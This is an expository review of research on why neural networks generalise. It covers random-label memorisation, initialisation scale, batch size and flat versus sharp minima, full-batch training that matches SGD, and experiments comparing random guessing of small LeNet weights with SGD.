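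The clearest evidence about the order in which networks learn patterns and noise comes from training sets that mix true and random labels. When Arpit and colleagues gave between 20% and 80% of the training images random labels, accuracy on clean validation images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set. Accuracy then fell as the network fitted the noise, while the critical sample ratio, a measure of the learned function's complexity, rose. Early stopping would have helped. But this doesn't show that the optimiser is responsible for the order. If simple functions fill most of parameter space, a path from a random start would probably reach them first even if the optimiser had no bias towards them.

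Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, derived the order in which a network with m hidden units learns signal and noise. The labels depend on one hidden direction in the inputs, plus noise. Early in training the network finds the direction, and training and test error fall together. It fits the noise only after a time proportional to m, when test error rises and the network loses the direction. Wider networks therefore overfit later. The analysis uses an approximation from statistical physics and assumes full-batch training with infinitesimal steps, so the ordering doesn't require noise from random batches. The ordering does depend on the initial network, because the preference for low complexity appears only if that network is simple enough.

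Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 convolutional networks on the same data from different initialisations. With true CIFAR-10 labels, the networks' predictions for unseen images largely agreed. With random labels, their predictions agreed on the training images but were confident and conflicting elsewhere, and across initialisations every class was equally likely to be predicted for a given test image. This rules out that the networks all predict the label of the nearest training image under a shared measure of distance.

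Attri and Guth also contradict one of the older measurements. Arpit and colleagues had found that larger training sets need more passes to fit, especially when they contain noise. In the newer experiments the number of passes needed to reach 95% training accuracy fell with the number of examples n, following

passes = a + b/n,

where b was about 75,000 for true labels, random labels and random pixels alike, and a was 10.3, 34.7 and 29.4 respectively. For random labels, that means about 59 passes with 3,125 images and 36 with all 50,000. Attri and Guth think that unrelated examples may help the network memorise one another. There is a duller possibility, which is that every run has a fixed start-up cost of about 75,000 image presentations, and a larger dataset gets through those in fewer passes.

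A network can memorise individual training images while also learning to generalise from true labels. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained an image classifier on true ImageNet labels and attached one extra layer, trained to predict a random label assigned to each image. This layer didn't affect the rest of the network, but by the end of training it recovered about 70% of the random labels. It failed when attached to an untrained network, so the features that identify individual images had developed during ordinary training. Penalising those features raised ImageNet test accuracy by 1.5 points, to 68.5%, but the same penalty lowered test accuracy on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

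### Starting from a memorised solution

If SGD strongly preferred simple solutions, it should find one even from a complicated starting point. Liu and colleagues built such starting points from the training images alone. They made several copies of every image, set a random subset of pixels in each copy to zero, gave each copy its own random label, and trained the network by plain SGD until it fitted everything it could. They then switched to the original images with their true labels. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, training accuracy on the true labels was at least 99.99% in every case, and the average test accuracies, in per cent, were:

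| Added to SGD | Ordinary start | Random-label start |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8 | 56.0 |
| Weight decay | 87.4 | 83.2 |
| Data augmentation | 93.4 | 89.4 |
| Momentum | 89.2 | 89.0 |
| Augmentation and weight decay | 94.7 | 94.2 |
| Augmentation and momentum | 93.4 | 92.8 |
| Weight decay and momentum | 89.1 | 88.9 |
| All three | 95.3 | 95.3 |

The pattern held across four architectures and four datasets, although the size of the loss varied. On CIFAR-100, plain SGD lost up to 40 points, while the DenseNet architecture lost comparatively little. Using more randomly labelled copies made the result worse, quickly at first and then more slowly.

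Plain SGD did badly because it hardly moved the weights. The distance from the random-label solution to the true-label solution was about 0.2 times the size of the final weights, compared with about 0.9 times for a run from an ordinary start. Similarly, gradient descent in linear regression stops at the interpolating solution nearest to its starting point. With all three additions, the distance was 12.4 times the size of the final weights, but this ratio somewhat overstates the movement because weight decay shrinks the final weights.

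Liu and colleagues take their results as evidence that explicit regularisation matters far more than people had thought. This is right for bad starting points, but plain SGD already generalises fairly well from ordinary ones. Momentum also complicates their argument, because it closes nearly the whole gap and is not a regulariser. At the usual setting of 0.9, it acts roughly like a step size ten times as large, so larger steps may be enough to escape a bad starting point.

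### Ordinary random starts can be bad too

Nobody pre-trains on random labels in practice, but Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, found a similar loss of test accuracy when ordinary random initial weights were too large. They trained ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 by plain SGD with a small step size of 0.001, and varied only the scale of the initial weights. Training accuracy exceeded 99.5% at every scale, but test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Training for 5,000 passes instead of 300 left the gap essentially unchanged.

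Increasing the step size to 0.1 narrowed the gap from 26.5 points to 8.1. Momentum, which had worked well for Liu and colleagues, barely helped at the small step size. Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter, cut the gap to 4.3 points without weight decay.

The effect of weight decay matches the prediction from linear regression surprisingly well. In linear regression, weight decay shrinks the part of the starting weights that the data don't constrain to about exp(−λS) of its original size, where λ is the strength of the penalty and S is the sum of all the step sizes. Das and colleagues found that the gap in their network was still 17.4 points at an estimated λS of 0.94, which would leave 39% of the unconstrained part, but below one point at 4.7, which would leave 1%. They treat the formula only as a guide because their network, a ResNet, isn't linear.

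The networks used batch normalisation, which complicates the interpretation of the experiment because it cancels the scale of the weights in the layers before it. Networks that start with large or small weights therefore compute much the same function at first, but a gradient step changes large weights by a much smaller proportion. With weights 25 times larger, the proportional change is about 625 times smaller. The poor results may therefore be due more to steps that were too small for the weights than to a bad initial function. This would also explain why increasing the step size helped.

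Das and colleagues conclude that the preference for simple solutions that matters in practice comes from regularisation accumulated during training, not from the network's initial bias. Their figures don't quite support that, because plain SGD reached 85.0% from the smallest initial weights. A standard recipe with larger steps, momentum, weight decay and augmentation reached 94.2% whatever the initial scale. That is a gain of about 9 points from the best start and 36 from the worst, close to the 10 and 39 points that the full recipe added for Liu and colleagues. The solution SGD finds depends on the initial weights, and explicit regularisation matters most when the start is bad.

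## Batch size, gradient noise and explicit regularisation in image classifiers

Liu and colleagues and Das and colleagues both found in experiments that larger steps helped plain SGD recover from bad starting points. SGD's steps are also noisy, because each batch gives only an estimate of the gradient over the whole training set. Many researchers have suggested that SGD generalises because this noise drives training out of sharp minima and into flat ones, which they argue generalise better.

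Flat minima are expected to generalise better because the test loss differs slightly from the training loss, so its minimum lies in a slightly different place. At a distance x from a minimum with curvature c, the loss is higher by about ½cx². If the two minima are 0.1 apart, a network at the training minimum has an extra test loss of 0.02 when the curvature is 4, and of 1 when the curvature is 200. The parameters at a flat minimum can also be written with fewer digits, because rounding them raises the loss only slightly, and bounds like the one Wilson uses give better guarantees for solutions with short descriptions.

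A random step large enough to move the parameters out of a narrow valley can still leave them inside a wide one, so noisy training should spend most of its time in wide valleys.

### Large batches and sharp minima

Averaging over more examples reduces the noise, so batch size offers a way to test the argument. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and with batches containing 10% of the training set. They used the Adam optimiser and continued until the loss stopped improving. To measure sharpness, they searched a small box around each solution for the largest loss f_max and calculated

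100 × (f_max − f) / (1 + f),

where f is the loss at the solution itself. The box allowed each parameter to change by 0.001 times its size plus one. Averages over five runs were:

| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch (%) | Test accuracy, large batch (%) | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 98.0 | 97.8 | 1.2 | 205 |
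| Fully connected, speech | 64.0 | 59.5 | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2 | 87.3 | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6 | 46.5 | 29.9 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1 | 57.8 | 12.8 | 422 |

Training accuracy was above 98% throughout. The large-batch solutions were between about 9 and 220 times as sharp as the small-batch ones, and they generalised worse on every task, though the difference on handwritten digits was tiny. Early stopping would not have helped, because test accuracy levelled off during training and never fell. The loss around the large-batch solutions rose steeply in only about 5% of directions.

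These results fit the argument well, but they don't show that sharpness caused the loss of accuracy, since batch size could have affected each separately. Keskar and colleagues also tried data augmentation and other remedies on the large-batch runs. The remedies narrowed the accuracy gap, but the solutions remained relatively sharp.

A large-batch run also makes far fewer updates in each pass through the data. Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, suspected that this was the real problem. They compared batches of 4,096 with batches of 128 (256 for the Wide ResNet) and corrected the differences one after another. They increased the step size by the square root of the ratio of the batch sizes. Then they computed batch normalisation over groups of 128 images, as in small-batch training. Finally, they trained for long enough to make the same number of updates.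 The accuracies on held-out images, in per cent, were:

| Network and data | Small batch | Large batch | Larger steps | Small normalisation groups | Equal updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-44, CIFAR-10 | 92.8 | 86.1 | 89.3 | 90.5 | 93.1 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 92.3 | 84.1 | 88.6 | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 61.3 | 51.5 | 57.4 | 57.5 | 63.2 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 73.7 | 68.2 | 69.1 | 71.2 | 73.6 |

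Each column includes the changes to its left. With all three changes, the gap disappeared. Hoffer and colleagues explain this by comparing early training to a random walk over rough ground, where higher barriers take exponentially longer to cross. In such a walk, the distance from the start grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, and they measured this pattern in the weights of ResNet-44. A run with fewer updates therefore stays closer to its starting point.

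This shows that large batches need not generalise worse, but it doesn't test whether good generalisation requires noise. The random part of each update has a variance proportional to η²/M, where η is the step size and M the batch size. Multiplying η by √32 when M grows 32-fold leaves that variance unchanged. The corrected large-batch runs therefore had about as much noise in each update as the small-batch runs, and they made the same number of updates.

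### One function with many curvatures

A model with two parameters shows what is wrong with measuring flatness by curvature. Suppose the model multiplies its input by uv, and its only training example has input 1 and label 1. The squared loss is

L(u, v) = (uv − 1)².

Every point with uv = 1 fits the example. All these points give the same function, so they have the same test error on any data. The loss stays at zero along the curve of solutions, but the curvature perpendicular to it is 2(u² + v²), which is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1).

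In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) proved that ordinary networks with rectified linear units (ReLUs) have the same problem. These units pass on positive signals unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, so multiplying the weights into a unit by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged. With a large enough factor, any minimum that has some curvature can become as sharp as one likes without changing the network's predictions.

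Dinh and colleagues proved that the connected low-loss region around every minimum of such a network has infinite volume (apart from minima with an all-zero layer), so measuring the size of the whole region doesn't help. In the example, the region where uv lies between 0.9 and 1.1 narrows as u grows, but its area between u = 1 and u = U is 0.2 ln U, which grows without limit. Measuring the region by its probability under a prior over the weights keeps the volume finite.

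The objection shows that a solution can generalise well without being flat. Flatness may still be a useful sign of generalisation among the solutions that training reaches, because SGD may rarely reach such lopsided ones.

### How step size and noise select flatter points

The step size limits which minima gradient descent can settle in. Near a minimum with curvature c, each step of size η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηc, so the distance shrinks only if c is below 2/η. With a step size of 0.1, the limit is 20, and the minimum at (1, 1) is stable. At the minimum (10, 0.1), the curvature is about 200 and the factor is about −19, so any small distance from the minimum grows about 19-fold at each step.

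Gradient descent that starts near a moderately sharp solution can move to a flatter one. For example, the starting point (4, 0.26) is close to a solution with curvature 32. With a step size of 0.1, each step overshoots by more than the last, and the loss climbs from 0.0016 to 33. The parameters then settle near (0.73, 1.38), where the curvature is about 4.8. This process is deterministic, so a bias towards flat points doesn't require noise. Moving to the flatter solution doesn't affect generalisation here, because both solutions compute the same function.

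Similar instabilities occur in neural networks. According to the University of Oxford's *New Study Explains Why Neural Networks Prefer “Flatter” Solutions*, Lawrence Wang and Stephen Roberts (2026) found that these instabilities steer gradient descent towards flatter regions by rotating the directions in which the loss curves most.

Noise can have the same effect with much smaller steps. If e = uv − 1 is the current error, one step of gradient descent on the example changes u² − v² to

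(u² − v²)(1 − 4η²e²).

As long as the error is moderate, every step therefore makes the two parameters more equal in size, which moves them towards the flattest solution, (1, 1). Without noise and with a small step size, the error vanishes quickly, so most of the imbalance remains. If the label is instead 0.5 or 1.5 at random on each step, the error never vanishes, and with a step size of 0.01 the imbalance halves about every 7,000 steps.

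Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, proved a general version of this result. When SGD gets close to a surface of solutions, noise keeps pushing the parameters off it and the gradient keeps pulling them back. These movements don't quite cancel, because the curvature varies along the surface. With random label noise and a very small learning rate η, the parameters therefore drift slowly towards solutions with lower total curvature, over a number of steps proportional to 1/η².

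They also found a case where this drift greatly improves generalisation. The model was a diagonal linear network with weights uᵢ² − vᵢ², and only κ of the d true weights were non-zero. SGD with label noise can recover the true weights from almost any starting point, using a number of examples proportional to κ ln d. Gradient descent from a very large starting point needs a number proportional to d. With 10 non-zero weights out of 100,000, κ ln d is about 115, while d is 100,000. Label noise thus produces the preference for sparse solutions that otherwise comes from starting near zero.

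The noise in this theorem differs from ordinary batch noise, which disappears when a network fits every example exactly under the squared loss, because the gradient on every batch is then zero. The drift continues only because the training procedure keeps randomising the labels, which is arguably a form of explicit regularisation.

### Full-batch training that matches SGD

The most direct way to test whether noise is necessary is to remove it. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with every gradient computed over all 50,000 images. Their baseline was well-tuned SGD with batches of 128, momentum, weight decay, random cropping and flipping, and 300 passes through the data. They kept the momentum, weight decay and augmentation in the full-batch runs and made these changes in turn:

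| Training | Updates | Training loss | Validation accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 117,000 | 0.0017 | 95.70 |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 0.52 | 75.42 |
| Ten times as many passes, new step-size schedule | 3,000 | 0.035 | 87.36 |
| Gradient clipping added | 3,000 | 0.0017 | 93.85 |
| Gradient penalty added | 3,000 | – | 94.70 |
| Step size doubled | 3,000 | 0.0016 | 95.54 |
| Penalty computed on groups of 32 images | 3,000 | 0.0016 | 95.68 |

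Most of the original 20-point gap came from poor optimisation. After only 300 updates, the full-batch network was far from fitting its training data. Longer training helped, but the loss kept spiking because the step size was close to the stability limit. Clipping reduces the damage from these spikes by shortening any gradient longer than 0.25 without changing its direction. With clipping, the training loss matched that of SGD, so only the remaining gap in held-out error (6.15%, compared with 4.30% for SGD) is clearly a difference in generalisation.

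The gradient penalty removed it. Geiping and colleagues split the training set into m fixed groups B and minimised

L(θ) + (η/4m) Σ ‖∇L_B(θ)‖².

The penalty comes from earlier theory on SGD. Because SGD takes steps of finite size, its average path follows the gradient of L plus this penalty more closely than that of L alone. For full-batch gradient descent, the extra term is only (η/4)‖∇L(θ)‖². The two terms differ because the average squared length of the group gradients equals the squared length of the full gradient plus the variance between groups. If two groups have gradients +1 and −1, the full gradient is zero and the full-batch term vanishes, while the average squared length is 1. The penalty therefore favours parameters at which the group gradients agree, an effect SGD has even without an explicit penalty.

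Several comparisons support this explanation. Adding the penalty to SGD raised its accuracy only from 95.70% to 95.81%, which is within the variation between runs, so SGD evidently already has most of the benefit. Doubling the step size without the penalty slightly lowered full-batch accuracy, to 93.75%. Simple random noise was a poor substitute for the noise of real batches. In the original full-batch run, adding a random vector to the gradient lowered accuracy to 61%, and multiplying the gradient by random factors raised it only to 79%. Clipping also mattered, since accuracy with the penalty but without clipping was 91.08%.

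The same recipe slightly outperformed SGD on ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121. On VGG-16, it needed a higher clipping limit and ended half a point behind SGD.

Random cropping and flipping also add noise, so Geiping and colleagues removed them too. Without augmentation, the full-batch method reached 89.17% accuracy, while SGD reached 84.32% with its usual settings and 90.07% with a doubled step size. They then made ten altered copies of each image before training and kept them fixed. On this dataset, deterministic full-batch training reached 95.11% and SGD 95.20%.

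Batch noise is therefore not necessary for good generalisation on CIFAR-10. But the experiment is weaker evidence about gradient descent itself, because the successful full-batch runs used weight decay, momentum, large steps and a penalty designed to imitate SGD. On the fixed dataset of ten copies, longer full-batch training without clipping or the penalty reached only 88.44%. Every run used weight decay, so its contribution is unknown. Every run also used gradients, so we can't tell whether gradient descent finds unusually good solutions or whether most solutions that fit these images would do as well.

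### Do flatter networks generalise better?

Geiping and colleagues' plots show a flatter loss around the networks trained with clipping and the penalty, which fits the idea that flatness helps. But testing the idea across many networks requires a measure that rescaling doesn't change. Adaptive sharpness is one such measure, and it perturbs every parameter in proportion to its size. In the two-parameter example, raising u and v by 1% gives uv = 1.0201 and a loss of about 0.0004 at every solution. Adding 0.01 to both parameters instead gives a loss of about 0.0004 at (1, 1) and 0.01 at (10, 0.1).

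In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues compared adaptive sharpness with test error in several large collections of networks. They used a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1 and would be strongly positive if flatter networks generalised better. For 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation was near zero or negative. They also studied 50 copies of the language model BERT that had been fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, each with a different random seed. On one set of unusual sentence pairs, the copies' error rates ranged from 45% to 95%, but the correlations with sharpness never exceeded 0.04.

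The ImageNet networks did not all fit their training data closely, which could have obscured the relationship between sharpness and generalisation. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore trained 200 ResNet-18s and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets trained with the same augmentation, flatter ones generalised better. But across all the ResNets, the correlation was 0.30 on one version of the measure and −0.36 on another. Among the transformers, it was as low as −0.68, so sharper networks tended to generalise better.

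The step size explains part of this pattern. Larger steps led to flatter networks, as the stability argument predicts. They often improve generalisation when a ResNet starts from random weights, but can harm it when a network starts from useful pre-trained weights. Andriushchenko and colleagues studied 72 versions of CLIP, an image model trained on a far larger dataset, most of them fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings. Large steps changed CLIP's existing features more, and the flatter versions did worse on sketches and other unusual images. Flatness may therefore accompany good generalisation in one setting and bad generalisation in another only because it is correlated with the step size.

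Even in a simple linear model, the right measure of sharpness depends on the task. Andriushchenko and colleagues analysed diagonal linear networks with weights uᵢvᵢ. With suitable scaling, the average effect of a perturbation depends on the sum of the absolute weights, while the worst-case effect depends on the largest. The weights (0, 3) are therefore flatter than (2, 2) on average but sharper in the worst case. The average measure suits problems with few non-zero weights, while the worst-case measure suits those with weights of similar size.

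### A newer measure based on predictions

Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, measure curvature relative to how quickly the network's predictions change. Their measure is

S = tr(G⁻¹H),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, G is the Fisher information matrix, which records how sensitive the predicted probabilities are to each parameter, and tr adds up the diagonal entries. Rescaling the parameters changes G and H in the same way, so the effects cancel. Ahmed and colleagues also argue that SGD concentrates at minima where S is small, and they derive a bound on test error that depends on S.

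The proof assumes that G has an inverse near every minimum. This assumption fails whenever the parameters can move without changing the predictions, as they can along uv = 1, and overparameterised networks usually have many such directions. The theory also assumes that the covariance of the batch noise equals (η/B)G, where B here is the batch size. Ahmed and colleagues' measurements support a covariance proportional to G but not the constant η/B, although they prove that their main conclusions still hold if the constant is different.

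Computing all of G is impractical for real networks, so the experiments used only its diagonal, which makes the measure only approximately unaffected by rescaling. Ahmed and colleagues report that it tracked generalisation better than ordinary curvature did in a three-layer network for handwritten digits and a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10. These results are encouraging but may not hold more broadly, since adaptive sharpness also looked good in small experiments before Andriushchenko and colleagues tested it more widely.

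### A flattest solution that memorises

*Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) disproved the weaker claim that the flattest networks always generalise, even if some sharp ones do too. It used a parity problem in which each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. The network has one hidden layer of ReLUs, and its sharpness is the total curvature of the squared loss.

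The answer depends on whether the hidden units have a bias, an adjustable constant added to each unit's input. Without biases, every flattest interpolating solution generalises once the number of training examples is somewhat larger than d. A unit without a bias is active for about half of all inputs, so it can't be active for only one training example.

A network with biases can fit its training data without generalising. Wen and colleagues constructed one with a hidden unit for each training example, which is active only for that example and produces its label. The network outputs zero for every other input. With 30 binary features and 100 training examples, it gives the correct label for 100 of about a billion possible inputs and fails on the rest. Another network classifies every input correctly with four hidden units, one for each combination of the first two features.

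Both networks have the lowest total curvature that any interpolating solution can have. At an exact fit, this curvature is

(2/n) Σ ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²,

where n is the number of training examples and ∇f(xᵢ) is the gradient of the network's output on example i with respect to its parameters. In both networks exactly one hidden unit is active for each training example, and suitable weights make these gradients as short as possible. The formula contains nothing about other inputs, where the two networks behave completely differently.

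Training can end at flat solutions that generalise poorly. Wen and colleagues used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which calculates each gradient after moving the parameters a short distance in the direction that increases the loss. On the parity problem with biases, SAM found a flatter solution than full-batch gradient descent with weight decay, but the solution generalised much worse. SAM's test performance began to deteriorate after 4,000 passes through the data.

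The result changed again when Wen and colleagues added a simplified form of layer normalisation, which rescales the vector of hidden units' outputs to a fixed length. They proved that in this network too, some of the flattest solutions memorise and others generalise. This time, SAM found one that generalised almost perfectly. Since both kinds of solution were equally flat, something other than flatness must have determined which one training reached.

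## Small image classifiers found by random guessing

Guess and check uses no gradients, unlike all of Geiping and colleagues' runs, but it is practical only for tiny training sets. Chiang and colleagues used it to argue that neural networks generalise well even without gradient descent. Peleg and Hein then repeated the experiment with different starting weights and found that SGD did far better than guessing.

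### Training without gradients

In the talk *Loss landscape is all you need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues describe using LeNet, a small convolutional network, to distinguish two classes of images from CIFAR-10 or from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The network had more than 10,000 parameters and only 2 to 32 training images. For each guess, they drew every parameter at random between −1 and 1.

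LeNet could fit the training images and still misclassify 10,000 test examples, so bad solutions existed. But the guessed networks did much better than linear models, and about as well as SGD-trained networks with a similar training loss. Chiang and colleagues concluded that neural networks can generalise from a few examples simply because good solutions take up more of parameter space than bad ones.

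Once a network classifies every training image correctly, scaling up its weights can make the training loss as low as one likes. To compare guessing with SGD at a similar training loss, Chiang and colleagues therefore rescaled each layer's weights to a standard size before calculating the loss, then compared the two methods separately within narrow ranges of this normalised loss. They used these ranges because most guessed networks had a fairly high loss, so SGD would have looked much better in a comparison of all the networks.

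But the volume hypothesis is about all the networks that fit the training data. If SGD tends to find the ones with low normalised loss, and those generalise better, then that tendency is part of its implicit bias. A comparison at equal loss leaves out this tendency, so it can only show whether SGD has any further advantage.

Chiang and colleagues also tried two gradient-free methods that can handle more examples and more classes. Pattern Search changes one parameter at a time, and Random Greedy Search tries random changes to the best solution so far. Both generalised about as well as SGD, so gradients were not essential for generalising on those tasks. But these results are only weak evidence about the role of volume. Both methods make small changes, so the network they end with depends on the route they took, which can bias the result even without gradients. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge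 that these larger experiments don't directly support the volume hypothesis.

### Why the training sets are so small

With two classes, a random network that did no better than coin tosses would match the labels of n images with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Collecting 2,000 networks that fit 16 images would then take about 131 million guesses, and for 32 images it would take about 8.6 trillion. With ten classes the probability would be 10⁻ⁿ, so finding a single network that fits 16 images would take about 10¹⁶ guesses.

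Random networks can do worse than coin tosses when there are very few images, because many of them give every image the same label and so can't fit a training set that contains both classes. On easy tasks with more images, they do far better than coin tosses. Peleg and Hein guessed networks that fitted 128 images of the digits 0 and 7. Coin tosses would take about 3 × 10³⁸ guesses, on average, to get all 128 labels right. This is strong evidence that the architecture biases random networks towards the true labels, which they match far more often than arbitrary functions do.

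*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) connects this kind of probability to generalisation. Let p be the chance that a random network agrees with the true classifier on essentially every input. Such a network fits any correctly labelled training set, so each guess succeeds with probability at least p. A network with test error above ε, on the other hand, fits n independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. Averaged over training sets, the share of fitting networks whose test error exceeds ε is therefore at most

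(1 − ε)ⁿ / p.

The number of examples that guess and check needs therefore grows with −log p. If one random network in a million matches the true classifier, 160 examples ensure that, on average, fewer than 5% of the networks that fit them have a test error above 10%. With 32 examples, the formula gives an upper limit far above 1 for this fraction, so it guarantees nothing. We need experiments to find out how well guessed networks generalise when the training set is small enough for guessing to be feasible.

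### Better starting weights for SGD

Peleg and Hein fitted 2,000 LeNets with SGD and 2,000 by random guessing to the same 16 MNIST images, eight 0s and eight 7s. They tested the networks on all 2,008 test images of those digits. SGD used batches of two images, a fixed step size and 60 passes through the data. With weights drawn uniformly from [−1, 1], as in the original experiment, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guessing.

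They then switched to Kaiming initialisation, the usual choice for ReLU networks, which gives smaller weights to units with more inputs so that signals stay roughly the same size from layer to layer. A unit with 256 inputs would typically get weights between about −0.15 and 0.15. SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%, while the accuracy of guessing did not change. SGD made about 74 mistakes on the 2,008 test images, and guessing made about 345.

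Guessing had similar accuracy for every starting distribution Peleg and Hein tried, because the scale of the weights hardly affects which class a ReLU network predicts. In a network without biases, multiplying all the weights in one layer by 5 also multiplies both class outputs by 5, so the same class still has the larger output. Drawing weights from [−0.2, 0.2] therefore gives the same mix of classifiers as drawing them from [−1, 1]. Peleg and Hein's LeNets did have biases, so the argument is only approximate for them.

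SGD is sensitive to scale because the gradient depends on the size of the outputs. Suppose a five-layer network like LeNet gives the correct class a lead of 0.01 on some training image. Multiplying the weights in every layer by 5 increases the lead by a factor of 5⁵ = 3,125, to about 31. The prediction stays the same, but the loss on that image falls from 0.69 to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, and the gradient almost vanishes.

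When it starts from large weights, SGD therefore practically stops once it has all 16 images on the right side of the boundary, even if some are very close to it. Peleg and Hein confirmed this by tracking the size of the gradient during training. When it starts from smaller weights, the loss is still noticeable at that point, and SGD keeps moving the boundary away from the training images, much as gradient descent provably does for linear classifiers. SGD also improved considerably when it started from weights in [−0.2, 0.2], so the benefit doesn't depend on using exactly the Kaiming initialisation.

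The original experiment had in effect compared guessing with SGD that stopped too soon. Chiang and colleagues expected SGD to look much better without the loss ranges, but Peleg and Hein used no loss ranges and found a gap of only 0.8 points from the same starting weights. So the two groups' SGD runs probably differed in some other way as well.

Peleg and Hein also looked at properly initialised networks after a single pass of SGD through the data, which is eight updates. These networks had about the same range of normalised losses as the guessed ones but were still more accurate, both on average and at equal loss. So reaching a lower loss is only part of SGD's advantage on this task.

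### Starting SGD from a guessed solution

Peleg and Hein ran SGD from 500 guessed networks that already classified all 16 training images correctly. Their loss wasn't zero, so SGD continued to change them. Almost all of them improved, and average test accuracy rose from 82.5% to 95%. If most networks that fit the training images were as good as the ones SGD finds, running SGD should have made little difference.

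SGD improved nearly every guessed network, so networks as good as SGD's must be uncommon among the guesses. The averages alone are weaker evidence about volume, because a large majority of excellent networks and a few terrible ones could in principle also average 82.8%. Peleg and Hein conclude that the functions SGD finds occupy a small part of the volume that fits these images.

This result need not conflict with the experiments of Liu and colleagues, where plain SGD did badly from a random-label start. A guessed network comes from the same distribution as ordinary starting weights and just happens to fit 16 images, so there is little reason to expect SGD to get stuck there. Peleg and Hein found no advantage in starting from a guessed network either, since the trained networks had much the same losses and accuracies as those from ordinary starts.

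### How to compare networks of different widths

Chiang and colleagues also reported that guessed networks improve as they get wider, which would mean good solutions take up a larger share of the volume in wide networks. Peleg and Hein argue that this finding comes from how the loss was normalised.

Let g be the network's output for one class minus its output for the other. The original normalisation divides g by the product of the layers' norms, where the norm of a layer is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Peleg and Hein instead divide g by its Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which g can change as the image changes. This ratio gives a minimum distance the image has to move before the predicted class changes. For example, if g is 6 and can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, the image has to move at least 3 units. The exact Lipschitz constant is hard to calculate,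 so they use the steepest slope of g at any training or test image. This can underestimate the constant, so the ratio they calculate is not a guaranteed minimum distance.

The product of norms usually overstates how quickly g can change, and the overstatement can be larger in wide layers. A layer that copies k signals doesn't amplify them, but its norm is √k. Going from 4 signals to 16 doubles the norm from 2 to 4 and halves the normalised output, even if the distance to the boundary stays the same. A comparison at equal loss would then match the wide network with narrow ones whose boundaries lie closer to the training images, making the wide network look better than it should.

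The choice of normalisation reverses the result for guessed networks:

| Guessed networks compared | Test accuracy as width increases |
|---|---|
| At equal loss, normalised by layer norms | Rises |
| At equal loss, normalised by the estimated Lipschitz constant | Falls |
| All together | Stays about the same |

The last two rows are compatible because accuracy can fall among both low-loss and high-loss networks while the overall average stays the same, if more of the networks have low loss. Suppose half of the narrow networks have low loss and 90% accuracy, and the other half have high loss and 80% accuracy, for an average of 85%. If 70% of the wide networks have low loss and average 88% accuracy, and the other 30% have high loss and average 78%, the overall average is also 85%.

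Peleg and Hein think their normalisation is the more accurate one, but they base their main conclusions on the average over all fitting networks, which needs no normalisation. That seems the right choice, because the volume hypothesis makes a prediction about this average.

### Width helps SGD, and depth helps neither

For the main comparison, Peleg and Hein varied LeNet's size from 269 to 43,746 parameters on the MNIST task. They also tested MLPs and a small ResNet, and used CIFAR-10 pictures of birds and ships as a second task. For each size and each number of training images, they collected 100 networks per method that fit those images, and repeated this with four different training sets.

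SGD improved with width in every case, and the wider networks it found had larger margins. The accuracy of guessing stayed about the same, apart from a slight gain for the narrowest LeNets on CIFAR-10, so random solutions did not overfit more even when the number of parameters grew roughly 160-fold. The probability that a random network fitted the training images also hardly changed.

This counts against Wilson's argument that extra parameters help by increasing the relative volume of good solutions. But the result may not hold for other networks. Pakman and colleagues found that random sampling did improve with width in networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1, and they attributed the disagreement to the particular networks and datasets.

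To study depth, Peleg and Hein started with a five-layer LeNet at a third of its full width and repeatedly removed the largest layer until only one convolutional and one fully connected layer remained. Guessing was consistently less accurate in deeper networks. With LeNet, SGD's accuracy stayed steady as depth increased on the easy task of telling 0 from 7, but fell on harder tasks, such as telling 3 from 5 or classifying CIFAR-10 images. Deeper random networks were also less likely to fit the training images, and margins shrank with depth under both methods.

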